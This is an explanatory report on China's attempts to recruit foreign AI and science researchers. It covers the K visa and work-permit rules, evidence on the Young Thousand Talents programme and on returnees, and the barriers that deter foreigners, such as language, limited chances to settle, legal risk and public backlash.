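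Some Chinese funding is specifically for foreigners. The National Natural Science Foundation has a separate fund for international scientists, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, runs the President's International Fellowship Initiative. China Daily describes the career of one fellow, the Nepali climate scientist Dambaru Ballab Kattel. He took his doctorate at the academy's university, did postdoctoral research in Germany and taught in Pakistan. In 2016 he returned on the fellowship to the institute where he had trained, and he is now an associate professor there. He already knew the country and his future colleagues when he accepted, so the move was much less of a risk than it would be for a stranger.

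If Hong Kong is counted as part of China, its offer to foreign researchers is among the country's more accessible. Hong Kong's universities work largely in English and the city runs its own immigration system, so a foreign academic there needs neither Mandarin nor a mainland visa. The Hong Kong government has set aside HK$3 billion to help universities attract leading scientists and build research facilities, according to Huxiu.

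Private employers are harder to approach. In *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?*, Loo (2026) describes a Shanghai recruiter who was receiving about 40 inquiries a day from people hoping to work in China. Loo reports that more foreigners are looking for jobs with Chinese firms, but few of the posts are in China. A company can hire foreign scientists in Singapore or California without requiring them to learn Chinese or move their families to China.

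### One researcher's route to Beijing

Meera, a hypothetical 29-year-old Indian researcher, has just finished a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Edinburgh. She speaks no Chinese, has never held a full-time job and would like to work at an AI company in Beijing.

She might begin with a K visa, to spend a few months visiting companies. Her age and degree seem to fit, but without an official checklist she can't know which documents to prepare, how long she could stay or whether her husband could come. An F visa, for exchanges and visits, is a safer choice for a short trip. It requires a letter from someone in China giving the purpose and dates of the trip and who will pay. A Danish classmate could make a short visit without a visa. Either of them could also interview by video.

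Suppose a company makes Meera an offer. Beijing has a special work-permit route for "outstanding young foreigners" aged 18 to 35, which the Beijing Municipal Government's *Guide for Pre-application for Outstanding Young Foreigners* opens to graduates of well-known universities in China or abroad. A career-service guide from Tsinghua University lists what she and the company must produce:

- a letter from the company explaining why it wants her
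- an employment contract in Chinese, with pay that in principle reaches at least the average wage of the city's urban employees
- a transcript with an average mark of at least 80 out of 100, or a B, and a recommendation from her university
- her passport, a certificate that she has no criminal record and the company's assurance that she is healthy enough for the job

A British doctorate usually comes without marks, so Meera would probably have to submit the transcript from an earlier degree. She doesn't need Chinese to qualify, although level four or above on the HSK, the standard Chinese test, would earn her up to five extra points. She can't control the other conditions. The company must belong to a sector or district that Beijing wants to develop, and must hire at least as many young Chinese people that year as young foreigners on this route. The city also caps the total number of places.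 The English guide dates from 2020, so she and the company would need to ask whether its terms still apply and what salary the authorities now expect.

Once Meera has her work permit notice, she applies for a Z visa. She submits the notice, the form, her passport, a photograph and proof that she lives legally in Britain, and the consulate may also interview her. Within 30 days of arriving in Beijing, she must apply to the police for a residence permit. Her husband needs a copy of that permit and proof of their marriage to apply for a long-stay family visa, so he will have to follow later. That visa is for joining a relative, so he will presumably need an employer and his own work permit if he wants to work.

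Meera will earn whatever she can negotiate above the wage floor at the company. She will have little access to public money at first. Qiming usually requires work experience abroad, which she lacks. She could instead apply to a university and seek support from the national fund for young talent, but she would be competing with people who have several more years of publications. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences might support her through the international fellowship, as one did for Kattel, if a group there wanted her.

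After a few years of strong results, the authorities might accept her as Category A. Her employer could then obtain a free R visa for her, valid for at least five years, and her husband would receive one of the same length.

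## Have the incentives brought anyone in?

Thousands of scientists of Chinese origin have returned to China since the government began recruiting abroad, and researchers who evaluated one well-known programme found that its recruits did well there. Few foreigners without Chinese origins seem to have come, in AI or in other fields. Ma and Yang's figures predate the K visa and the newest grants, and nobody appears to have tested yet whether these measures work.

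### Timing

The researchers in Ma and Yang's sample submitted their papers to NeurIPS in May 2025, and the conference accepted them in September. The State Council made the K visa available from 1 October, so everyone in the sample had written their paper before anyone could hold the visa. Qiming and the national fund for young scientists also held extra grant rounds in the summer of 2025, but anyone who won an award in those rounds would have moved after the submission deadline.

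The visa could still have affected the figures through researchers who moved after publishing. Stan reports that the career histories run up to each author's current employer, and researchers can update their own profiles. If Ma and Yang collected the profiles in mid-2026, their count of foreigners in China could include someone who published at NeurIPS from Toronto, moved to Beijing that January and updated their profile. Ma and Yang present their results as a picture of 2025, which suggests they collected the profiles earlier but doesn't prove it.

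Even with a late date, the effect would have been tiny. Raising the foreign share of the researchers in China from 2.8 to 3.8 percent would have taken about 42 such people, all arriving within months of the launch.

The low foreign share therefore isn't evidence that the K visa has failed. IANS's inference that Beijing's efforts have had limited success can apply only to older programmes. The Thousand Talents Plan dates from 2008 and its branch for young scientists from about 2011, so foreign recruits had plenty of time to appear on papers from 2025. Ma and Yang found 118 people of foreign origin in China, some of them probably students, so the older programmes can't have drawn many foreigners into this part of AI.

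The study can't show how many foreigners the programmes drew, because it has no comparison group. Without the programmes, the sample might have included 60 foreigners, or 115. The study also can't measure the programmes' effect on returnees, their main target, because it doesn't count them separately.

A better test would compare similar foreign researchers who differ only in whether they qualify for the visa, such as those just below and just above its age limit. If more of the younger group moved to China after October 2025, and there had been no such gap before, the visa would be the likely reason. But the government hasn't published the age limit, so for now nobody outside it can tell who belongs in which group. The NeurIPS 2026 papers will at least be the first at that conference to have been submitted after the visa existed.

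### K visa numbers

The Chinese government does not appear to have published how many K visas it issued, or how many people entered on one, in 2025 or 2026. It does publish figures on border crossings. The National Immigration Administration's *Border Crossings Hit Record High in 2025, Approaching 700 Million* (2026) reports that officers inspected 697 million travellers that year, 14.2 percent more than in 2024. People's Daily Online's *Foreign arrivals surge in third quarter* (2026) reports that foreigners made 11.6 million trips into China in the third quarter of 2026, up 15.6 percent on a year earlier. Most of these travellers were presumably tourists and business visitors, so the growth does not show how many scientists came to work.

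A K visa count would probably be hard to interpret even if one were published, because 8.99 million of those 11.6 million trips were visa-free. A researcher from a country with visa-free entry can spend a week visiting laboratories in Shanghai without applying for a visa, so the K visa matters most to people from other countries. A low count could mean that few young scientists were interested, or that many of those interested could enter without a visa.

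Few people can have used the visa in its first months, while embassies still had no published procedure for it. *Not China's H-1B* (2025), a commentary from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, called the visa "largely theoretical" in mid-December. The news site Domino Theory reports that the government has carried out the policy cautiously after a backlash on Chinese social media, where many users expected it to bring in Indian engineers. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run Global Times, argued in response that China has too few foreigners.

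The visa may have become easier to obtain since then. The law firm guide *Thị thực tài năng toàn cầu mới của Trung Quốc* describes applicants using China's ordinary online visa system. They submit bank statements, medical results and proof of a science degree or research job, and Americans pay the standard $140 for a single entry. The guide cites "consular practice" as its basis. But law firms that advise migrants benefit from describing a visa as available, so this is weak evidence that consulates are issuing many of them.

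### The Young Thousand Talents programme

There is much better evidence about the branch of the Thousand Talents Plan for younger scientists. In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing* (*Science*, 2023), Shi, Liu and Wang studied the first four groups of scientists selected, between 2011 and 2013. They examined who accepted the offer and how those who accepted fared in China.

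Researchers compared recruits to China's Young Thousand Talents programme with 73 scientists who had turned it down and stayed abroad. *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives the number of recruits as 399. Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists* gives 339, so one figure is probably a misprint. If the two groups include everyone who received an offer, about one in six refused.

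| Before the decision | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank among young US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

Those who declined and those who accepted were fairly similar as scientists, but most of those who declined already had a faculty post and research money, while most of those who accepted were working in somebody else's laboratory with hardly any funding of their own. The programme offered a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan and a start-up grant of 1 million to 3 million yuan, which was a much bigger improvement for those who accepted than for those who declined.

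Shi and his co-authors matched each recruit with a scientist of similar education and early record who had stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. This suggests that far more of them were running their own research.

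Adjusting for funding and team size cut the recruits' lead in last-author papers from 2.4 times to 1.4 times, so these resources account for roughly seven-tenths of the gap. The recruits did especially well in chemistry and the life sciences, where laboratories need expensive equipment and large teams.

These comparisons are better at measuring the effect of moving than the effect of the offer. Everyone in the first comparison had received an offer, including the 73 who refused, so it can't show how many of the recruits would have gone back to China without one. The matching in the second is careful, but a scientist who moves to China to start a laboratory may be more ambitious than one with the same publications who stays. All of these people decided before the AI boom, and a young machine-learning researcher today may be weighing a Chinese grant against a company salary.

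Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that very few non-Chinese researchers took part in the programme. Many postdoctoral researchers from other countries surely also had small budgets and no laboratory of their own, so more of them should have come if money and independence had been enough.

### Later evidence on returnees

A 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou covers a longer period and far more people. They followed more than 1.2 million authors in highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences from 2003 to 2022. They identified ethnically Chinese scientists by name and counted them as returnees when their affiliation changed from an overseas institution to one in China. The number returning each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Stanford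 SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. In total, nearly 10,000 returned, more than half of them from the United States.

This method misses every foreigner without a Chinese name. It also counts a scientist born and educated in California as a returnee if he has a Chinese name and takes a job in Nanjing. The data don't include AI conferences, so the paper can show only that returning became much more common in other sciences.

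The paper also suggests that China has been getting stronger scientists over time. Between 2003 and 2022, the return rate of the better-cited half of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States rose by about three percentage points relative to that of the other half. Nearly all of that change came from chemistry. Returning chemists did better than similar colleagues who stayed in America, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs. Shi and his co-authors had found that recruits in the life sciences did well. The results don't strictly conflict, since one team counted papers and the other used citations, but they make it risky to assume that AI will follow the pattern of another field.

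Returnees also seem to help the people around them. Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad and then worked with a returnee for the first time. These scientists' citation-based quality score rose by about 8 percent in the year of that first joint paper and by about 15 percent three years later. At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a 17 percent gain among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author. This seems too large to be the effect of one new colleague alone. Institutions that attract returnees may be improving for other reasons, and although Ru and colleagues account for how strong each institution already was, they can't completely rule this out.

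This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the government's programmes. More scientists returned while the programmes were running, but Chinese research budgets and universities were also growing. The rise in returns also didn't make Chinese science more dependent on foreign training. *The number of China’s elite scientists who have been trained abroad* (Udesky, 2026) describes a study of the careers of China's leading scholars. Most had spent their whole careers in the country, and fewer than before had trained abroad. This can happen even as more scientists return, if scientists trained at home are reaching the top faster than returnees are arriving.

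The closest equivalent for AI is Sheehan and Zhuang's study of 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions, ten of whom had returned to China by 2025. The 100 were all the researchers of that description in a sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the roughly 1,250 Chinese graduates in America in Ma and Yang's sample returned at the same rate, about 125 would be in China six years later. That is slightly more than all the foreign-origin researchers Ma and Yang found there, even though most people would call a 10% return rate low.

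### Arrivals in 2026

No official database lists the scientists who move to China, so the recent evidence consists mostly of journalists' counts. The news agency AFP reviewed announcements by universities and researchers and found at least 20 prominent experts in science and technology who had moved within a year. The South African newspaper The Star published its report as *Top scientists are choosing China* (2026). By September, more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for China since the start of the year, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). The two counts may include some of the same people, so they can't simply be added together.

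The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) gives names. The newspaper writes that dozens of people made the move in the first half of the year and that it picked ten whose stories had "resonated with our readers". Eight of them were:

| Scientist | Field | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling Haibin | AI | Stony Brook University | Westlake University, Hangzhou |
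| Liang Jie | Computer vision, a branch of AI | North America | China |
| Jiang Jianfeng | Semiconductors | MIT | Peking University |
| Zhang Kai | Cell structure | Yale | China |
| Dai Liang | Astrophysics | United States | Shanghai |
| Chih-Ying Su | Neurobiology | University of California San Diego | Shenzhen Academy of Medical Sciences |
| Chen Peipei | Energy | Cambridge | Hong Kong |
| Omar Yaghi | Chemistry | United States | Tsinghua University |

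Two of the eight work in AI. The newspaper describes Liang, Jiang, Zhang and Dai as returning to China. Ling, Su and Chen have Chinese names, though the list doesn't show where they grew up or took their first degrees. Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, is the only one clearly without Chinese origins. The newspaper chose the names for their appeal to readers, so the proportions aren't reliable. If anything, the list probably over-represents foreigners, because a famous foreigner moving to China is unusual news.

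The incentives are unlikely to explain all the returns, given the reasons these scientists give for moving. The South China Morning Post mentions a shortage of funding in the West and a lack of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects there. Yisu Zhou of Duke Kunshan University told Times Higher Education that American science policy had accelerated the departures. A scientist who leaves because an American grant has ended may well accept Chinese money, but might have moved without it. Some of the attraction is professional. Jiang was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing a PhD, while most academics wait eight to ten years. Much the same opportunity drew the young recruits a decade earlier.

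Some of the best-known returnees went back to start their own companies. Zijing Wu (2026), in a Financial Times column that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan printed in Arabic, reports that Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI decided to return to China in 2019. Yang turned down Apple, which had even suggested a job in its Beijing office, and postdoctoral places at Stanford and MIT. Other Chinese founders told Wu that starting a company was easier in China, partly because they had wide networks there. One thought his start-up would have been worth at least ten times as much in the United States but still preferred China for building self-driving technology. A visa would have made no difference to any of these people, and Wu doesn't attribute any of their decisions to a government grant.

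Companies also recruit returnees directly. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese technology company Tencent, and KrASIA reports that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to look for returnees. Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the DeepSeek authors who had trained in America and found that the length of their stay did little to predict whether they went back. Wu puts the share who returned at 70 percent, or about 56 of the 80 people. Because everyone on that list wrote papers for a Chinese company, it contains a larger share of returnees than a list of all the Chinese researchers who trained in America would.

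### Arrivals without Chinese origins

It is much harder to find a named AI researcher without Chinese origins who has taken a full-time post in China. Such people must exist, since some of the 118 in Ma and Yang's sample presumably have jobs and foreign passports. But they rarely appear in these press reports, while returnees in AI appear often.

Among the senior names, Yaghi comes closest to being a foreign AI recruit, because the new job is to lead a research centre at Tsinghua that uses AI. But Yaghi is a chemist and unlikely to show up in a count of NeurIPS authors. The K visa would not have been the reason for the move, since it is meant for young people.

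The only foreigner in AI whom The Star quotes is Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian doctoral candidate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He said he had heard about "amazing advanced labs" and government money for AI and quantum research, and was impressed by the scale of the work and "how fast things get built". Academics told AFP that China is becoming popular even with people whom the government isn't trying to recruit, particularly those early in their careers. Jebali's account fits that, because part of the appeal for him was public spending on laboratories rather than a personal offer to come.

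Students like Jebali may be China's most promising source of foreign AI researchers. They already live in China, they know the laboratories, and many will speak some Chinese by graduation. If they stay, they will add to the foreign workforce, though no programme recruited them from abroad.

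## Why do so few foreign researchers move to China?

Language, family ties and the small number of jobs open to foreigners probably explain most of the shortage. Poor prospects of settling permanently make it worse. Chinese and American politics and law probably put some people off too, but there is little evidence of how many. Nobody appears to have surveyed foreign AI researchers who considered China and went elsewhere, so the evidence for every cause is indirect.

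Thousands of Chinese scientists have returned from abroad to the same universities and companies that few foreigners join. Drawbacks that both groups face, such as long working hours, therefore can't by themselves explain why many returnees come and few foreigners do. They can still matter, because a returnee may accept them to be near their parents, a reason that a Canadian doesn't have.

### Language, family and daily life

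In March 2025, *Nature* polled its readers about leaving the United States, and about 1,650 researchers working there replied. Most of those who wanted to leave preferred places where they had collaborators, friends or family, or where they knew the language, according to Huxiu. A postdoctoral researcher from Toronto working in Boston probably has none of these in Shanghai, though a Chinese colleague may have all of them. The poll covered all sciences and only people who chose to answer, so it can't show how many AI researchers ruled out China because of the language. But it is consistent with Chinese scientists returning while others stay away.

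Machine-learning researchers write their code and most of their important papers in English, so a foreigner in a Chinese laboratory can do the technical work without knowing Chinese. But most Chinese laboratories and companies hold their meetings, run their group chats and fill in their forms in Chinese. A doctoral student can get by with a helpful supervisor, but a professor has to manage staff, sit on committees and apply for grants. The language is therefore probably a bigger problem for senior researchers, whom the talent programmes most want.

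Huxiu's essay imagines a 30-year-old postdoctoral researcher choosing between two or three offers. The researcher wants to know how soon they could run a laboratory, whether the money and the visa would last, how the move would affect their family, and where they could work if the research failed. China does well on how soon researchers can run a laboratory and where else they can work. In Beijing's Haidian district, two of the country's best universities are a short commute from AI companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

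Moving with a family is harder. A partner who wants to work needs a permit too, and state schools teach in Chinese. International schools in Beijing and Shanghai often charge more than 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) a year for each child. A university may pay these fees for a famous professor, but probably not for a junior one.

Long hours are a common complaint. Chinese technology companies became notorious for "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, which China's Supreme People's Court declared illegal in 2021. Chinese researchers have since complained to journalists about long hours and fierce competition at fast-growing firms, but said that the strong job market, interesting work and closeness to family outweighed these drawbacks. Most foreigners would benefit from the job market and the work but wouldn't be near family. Some American AI start-ups now expect similar hours,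 so staying in San Francisco doesn't guarantee a shorter week.

Internet access is another everyday irritation. China blocks Google, including Google Scholar, which many scientists use to find papers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Universities and companies can often get around the blocks, and Chinese models are good enough for many tasks. This seems unlikely to make someone turn down an excellent job, though it could be the deciding reason to refuse an ordinary one.

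Access to computing power may matter more to an AI researcher. American export controls keep the most advanced chips in a few places, and Huxiu argues that computing power now attracts talent in its own right. Someone who wants to train very large models therefore has a good professional reason to prefer California. But returnees accept the same shortage of chips, so the shortage can explain only part of the difference.

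### The chance to settle

Foreigners who move to China have little prospect of staying permanently. China gave permanent residence to just 20,000 foreigners from 2004 to 2020, according to The Diplomat's *China Wants to Attract More Young Foreign Talent. Nationalists Don’t* (2025), which cites Chinese state media. Zhang, a South China Morning Post reporter, says China issued 12,000 permanent residence cards in the scheme's first 14 years. Both figures could be right if approvals sped up at the end of the period, but China doesn't appear to publish a regular count that would confirm this.

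China's 2004 rules for permanent residence favoured people in senior posts. An employee could qualify after four years as an associate professor or in a higher position, which left out postdoctoral researchers and ordinary engineers. In 2019 the National Immigration Administration opened another route for foreigners with doctorates, but only those of Chinese descent. People who fit none of the official categories can't apply, according to its *Guidelines for Approval of Foreign Nationals' Eligibility for Permanent Residence in China*, and the agency can cancel a status it has already granted.

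Citizenship is even rarer. The Diplomat writes that there is "essentially no path" to it. China's 2020 census counted about 16,600 naturalised citizens in a population of 1.4 billion.

China Daily's *Around 850,000 foreigners living in China* reports that the same census found around 850,000 foreigners on the mainland. More recent figures count permits or visas rather than people. The OECD reports that China issued 712,000 residence permits to foreigners in 2023, a third of them for work. The total was 15 percent lower than in 2019, according to The Diplomat. The National Immigration Administration gives a much larger figure for 2025, but this includes visas as well as residence permits, so it doesn't show that the foreign population grew.

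| Foreigners in mainland China | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Living there, by census | 2020 | about 850,000 |
| Residence permits issued | 2023 | 712,000 |
| Of these, for work | 2023 | 237,000 |
| Of these, for study | 2023 | 208,000 |
| Visas and residence permits issued | 2025 | 2.02 million |
| Permanent residence granted | 2004–2020 | about 20,000 |

These figures cover people in all occupations, including language teachers and factory managers, so they can't show how many AI researchers stayed away because they couldn't settle. Being able to settle probably matters to a researcher with young children who is comparing Beijing with Toronto, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to spend three years in Beijing. Canada offers skilled workers a fairly clear route to citizenship.

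Chinese officials say the system is improving. At a press conference in January 2026, the immigration agency described a set of procedures running from the entry visa to permanent residence, which it said had brought in urgently needed foreign talent. Huanqiu's *国家移民管理局:2025年多项出入境创新举措实施*, a state media report of the event, gives no figure for how many people came. Some paperwork has become easier. For example, foreigners can usually renew their digital work permits online. This makes it easier to live in China for a while, but doesn't change who can stay.

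### Chinese politics and law

The Academic Freedom Index, which a team of European political scientists compiles, puts China among the world's most restricted countries. Many machine-learning researchers would never notice the restrictions, because work on problems like faster training methods gives them little reason to touch a forbidden subject. The restrictions could easily affect researchers who study police use of facial recognition or how chatbots answer political questions.

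Rules on data and secrets affect more people. China's 2021 data security law restricts the export of data the government classes as important, and a 2023 revision of the anti-espionage law extended it to documents and data that bear on national security. The authorities have wide discretion to decide which documents and data those are. A foreigner at a Chinese AI company might therefore hesitate to discuss unfinished work with a former supervisor in London, though such conversations are ordinary in this field.

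Reports of travel restrictions at AI companies mostly concern Chinese staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The exit clause in the rules that took effect in September 2026 applies only to Chinese citizens. But under Chinese law, the authorities can stop a foreigner who is a suspect in a criminal case from leaving the country, and a court can order the same for a foreigner involved in an unresolved civil case. A dispute with an employer over trade secrets could lead to either kind of case.

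These restrictions should discourage returnees more than foreigners, yet returnees are the ones who come. This suggests that they aren't the main reason so few foreigners move to China, though more Chinese researchers might return if the restrictions were lifted.

In 2022, The Star's *China’s talent war tussle as red tape, US tensions shrink labour pool* blamed bad relations with the United States, strict immigration policy and coronavirus controls for keeping foreign talent out. China dropped the coronavirus controls a few months later and then let citizens of dozens more countries visit without a visa. But the foreign share of AI researchers in China stayed at about 3 percent between the 2022 and 2025 NeurIPS samples. Three years may be too short for a recovery to appear in research papers, because many foreign researchers would first have to come as students. In the 2022–23 academic year,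 China had about 254,000 foreign students, 24 percent fewer than in 2019, according to the OECD.

### American penalties

A researcher who takes Chinese money may find it harder to work in the United States afterwards. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several scientists on charges of hiding Chinese ties. A jury convicted the best-known defendant, Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, in 2021 of lying about taking part in the Thousand Talents Plan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 barred scientists from federal research grants while they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a term defined largely with Chinese schemes in mind.

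An American professor who joins such a programme part-time now has to give up the main source of research money at home. The rule should matter less to an engineer who expects to spend a career in companies, and hardly at all to a Brazilian who never plans to work in America. It also doesn't ban people who have left a programme. But a university or an AI company might still distrust someone who has spent five years at a Beijing laboratory, and researchers have to decide whether to go without knowing how likely that is.

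The Singaporean broadcaster CNA describes this sort of uncertainty in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), reporting that visa limits, security reviews and scrutiny of travel now affect decisions that used to be mostly about careers. Li, an analyst at a Singapore research school, told CNA that the most senior people may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less freely. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, because a famous scientist who regrets moving to China can probably find a job elsewhere much more easily than a recent graduate can.

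Strict treatment in the United States can also push people towards China. Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

### The backlash against the K visa

Few people in China noticed the K visa when the government announced it in August 2025. It drew wide attention there only in late September, after Indian media compared it to the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, according to Marketplace's *China's "H-1B" talent visa gets praise abroad and backlash at home* (2025). The United States had just imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications, and many Chinese social media users concluded that Indians who could no longer afford the American visa would come to China instead.

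McCarthy reports in *China's jobless youth aren't happy with a plan to attract foreign professionals* that hashtags about the visa drew roughly half a billion views in two days. Some of the anger was about jobs. Youth unemployment had reached 18.9 percent in August, and a record 12.2 million new graduates were looking for work. In one popular comment, a user asked why China needed talent from overseas when so many people with master's degrees couldn't find jobs. Others thought a bachelor's degree was too low a requirement for the visa.

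Much of the rest was racist. Users compared Indians to cockroaches and shared videos of the 2020 border clashes between the two countries' soldiers. People called Henry Huiyao Wang, president of the Center for China and Globalization, a race traitor after he praised the visa, according to The New York Times' *China Wants Foreign Scientists. The Public Says No, Thanks*. *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?* (2025), a survey of Chinese commentary by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, found that hostility came mainly from younger people, some of whom called foreign recruits "foreign garbage". It also found that some commentators welcomed the visa as a chance to gain on the United States.

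The government defended its policy but played down how much would change. The foreign ministry said that China welcomed talented people from around the world to "come and find their footing". People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, later accused critics of "spreading bizarre theories" and argued that China needed the world's best talent to compete, but added that the visa "should not be equated with immigration". A foreign scientist could reasonably conclude from these statements that China wanted their work but was not inviting them to stay.

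The backlash can't explain the small number of foreigners in Ma and Yang's sample, because those researchers had submitted their papers four months before it began. It could still reduce later arrivals. An Indian graduate who reads the abuse may decide to apply elsewhere, although nobody seems to have measured how many have. Posts on social media don't represent public opinion as a whole, but they may also make officials more cautious. In 2020 the government proposed wider access to permanent residence for wealthy and highly skilled foreigners, but a similar outcry led it to withdraw the plan for revision.

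### How much Chinese employers want foreigners

China may have few foreign researchers because few want to come, or because few Chinese employers want to hire them. In the first case, Chinese laboratories would have posts for foreigners that they couldn't fill, and in the second, foreigners would be applying and not getting jobs.

Recent evidence from recruiters looks more like the second. Loo cites Tim Ye, the chief executive of the recruitment platform HiredChina, as saying that the number of foreigners seeking jobs in China has nearly doubled since 2023. Views of the site's job advertisements suggest that interest in Chinese employers, at home and abroad, has grown at least fivefold. The number of foreigners coming to work in China has risen much more slowly. Ye says Chinese companies mainly want foreigners for their overseas branches, where they need people who understand local customers.

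Opinion abroad has also moved in China's favour. In a Pew Research Center survey published in July 2026, nearly half of people across 20 countries viewed China positively, compared with 36 percent for the United States. Younger people were usually more positive about China. One morning that month, Miriam Wickertsheim, a recruiter in Shanghai, found more than a hundred messages from people abroad asking about work.

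Few of those people were AI researchers, though. Wickertsheim heard from teachers, technicians and a carpenter, among others, and clicking on an advertisement doesn't mean someone would move to Beijing. Ye's business also benefits from growing interest. This evidence shows that demand limits foreign hiring in China generally, but the market for people who can build large AI models may be different.

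The available evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies do recruit abroad, but mostly for Chinese researchers. KrASIA reported that the companies with booths at NeurIPS were looking for returnees. Hsiao noted in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) that Chinese AI companies also have good candidates at home, including some who have never trained or worked abroad. A company that can hire such people has little reason to handle a foreigner's visa paperwork unless that foreigner has rare skills.

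Some evidence suggests that Chinese employers do want researchers from abroad. According to a September headline in The Straits Times, Chinese technology giants were offering AI graduates trained in Singapore annual packages starting at $200,000, presumably in Singapore dollars. Pay that high suggests strong demand for these graduates. But many AI graduates in Singapore are Chinese citizens, and Chinese companies also have research offices there, so the offers may bring few foreigners to China. Chinese universities have some demand for foreign researchers too, since Wuhan advertised its professorships worldwide.

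Language makes it hard to tell whether few foreign researchers want to work in China or few Chinese employers need them. Suppose a Beijing start-up has two equally good applicants, one from Zhejiang University and one from Delhi who speaks no Chinese. If it hired the second, it would have to hold meetings in English or leave a colleague out of them, so it will probably choose the first. It then appears not to have needed a foreign researcher, although the two applicants would have had an equal chance if the team already worked in English.

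Records of applications, offers and refusals by nationality would make it much easier to tell whether Chinese universities make few offers to foreign researchers or whether many of those researchers refuse. Shi and colleagues had similar records for the Young Thousand Talents programme, but almost everyone with an offer was Chinese. A Chinese university could show which explanation fits its own case by publishing the same figures for foreign applicants.

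### Singapore and other comparisons

Singapore shares some of China's drawbacks but not others. It doesn't allow dual nationality, and its government restricts political speech and protest. But its universities work in English, and nearly a third of the people living there are neither citizens nor permanent residents. In a typical recent year, Singapore granted permanent residence to about 35,000 people, more than China did in total between 2004 and 2020.

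Singapore's universities have done well in AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. The ranking doesn't show how many of their researchers are foreign. Huxiu writes that young AI researchers who aren't of Chinese origin still prefer the United States, but that places like Singapore are drawing some of them away.

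Singapore's example suggests that a ban on dual nationality and limits on political speech don't necessarily keep foreign researchers out. It doesn't show whether language or settlement matters more, because Singapore does better than China on both. With about six million people, Singapore also needs foreigners far more because, unlike China, it can't staff two leading universities from its own graduates. Many of the foreigners in Singapore's AI laboratories are Chinese and wouldn't count as foreign-origin researchers if they moved to China.

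A comparison with South Korea helps separate the effect of politics from other causes. South Korea is a democracy with far more academic freedom than China, and it doesn't block Google, yet only about 7 percent of its researchers in the 2025 sample took their first degree abroad. Like China, it has a working language that few foreigners speak and a good supply of local graduates. If China lifted its political restrictions and changed nothing else, its foreign share might still be closer to South Korea's than to Europe's 44 percent.

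Hong Kong is perhaps the closest comparison, because it is under Chinese sovereignty but has English-speaking universities, mostly open internet access and permanent residence after seven years. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says it has recruited more than 100 leading scholars since October 2022, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong more than 150 since 2023, according to Huxiu. Both recruited them after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city in 2020. The first university recruited partly from mainland China, so the totals don't show how many scholars came from outside the country.

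China does attract some foreigners, such as the Tunisian doctoral candidate Mejed Jebali. The Korea Times' *Why a Mongolian computer engineering student is leaving Korea for China* (2026) profiles Michelle, a 22-year-old undergraduate researcher at Gachon University near Seoul. It blames meagre support, laboratories that exclude foreigners, difficult visa procedures and poor job prospects for driving students like her out of South Korea. A Chinese university could improve on all four without teaching in English or offering citizenship.

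## How did China build its AI workforce without them?

Nearly all of China's elite AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees at Chinese universities. The share of the world's NeurIPS authors with undergraduate degrees from those universities has almost doubled since 2019, and so has the share of these graduates who work in China.

### More graduates, and more of them in China

The 2019 figures below come from MacroPolo's first tracker, as Sheehan and Zhuang report them. The later figures come from Ma and Yang's feature for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

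| NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of these graduates who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates working in China, as a share of all authors | 11% | 26% | 39% |

Growth in the number of Chinese graduates and the rise in the retention rate contributed about equally to the increase in the bottom row, which is the first row multiplied by the second. Either change alone would have raised the bottom figure from 26 percent in 2022 to about 32 percent in 2025. Together they added 13 points, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because the higher retention rate also applied to the extra graduates.

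The 2019 column is based on only 675 authors, about 196 of them Chinese graduates, so its retention rate could be off by seven percentage points in either direction. But The Economist reports almost the same retention rates, at about a third in 2019, 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025.

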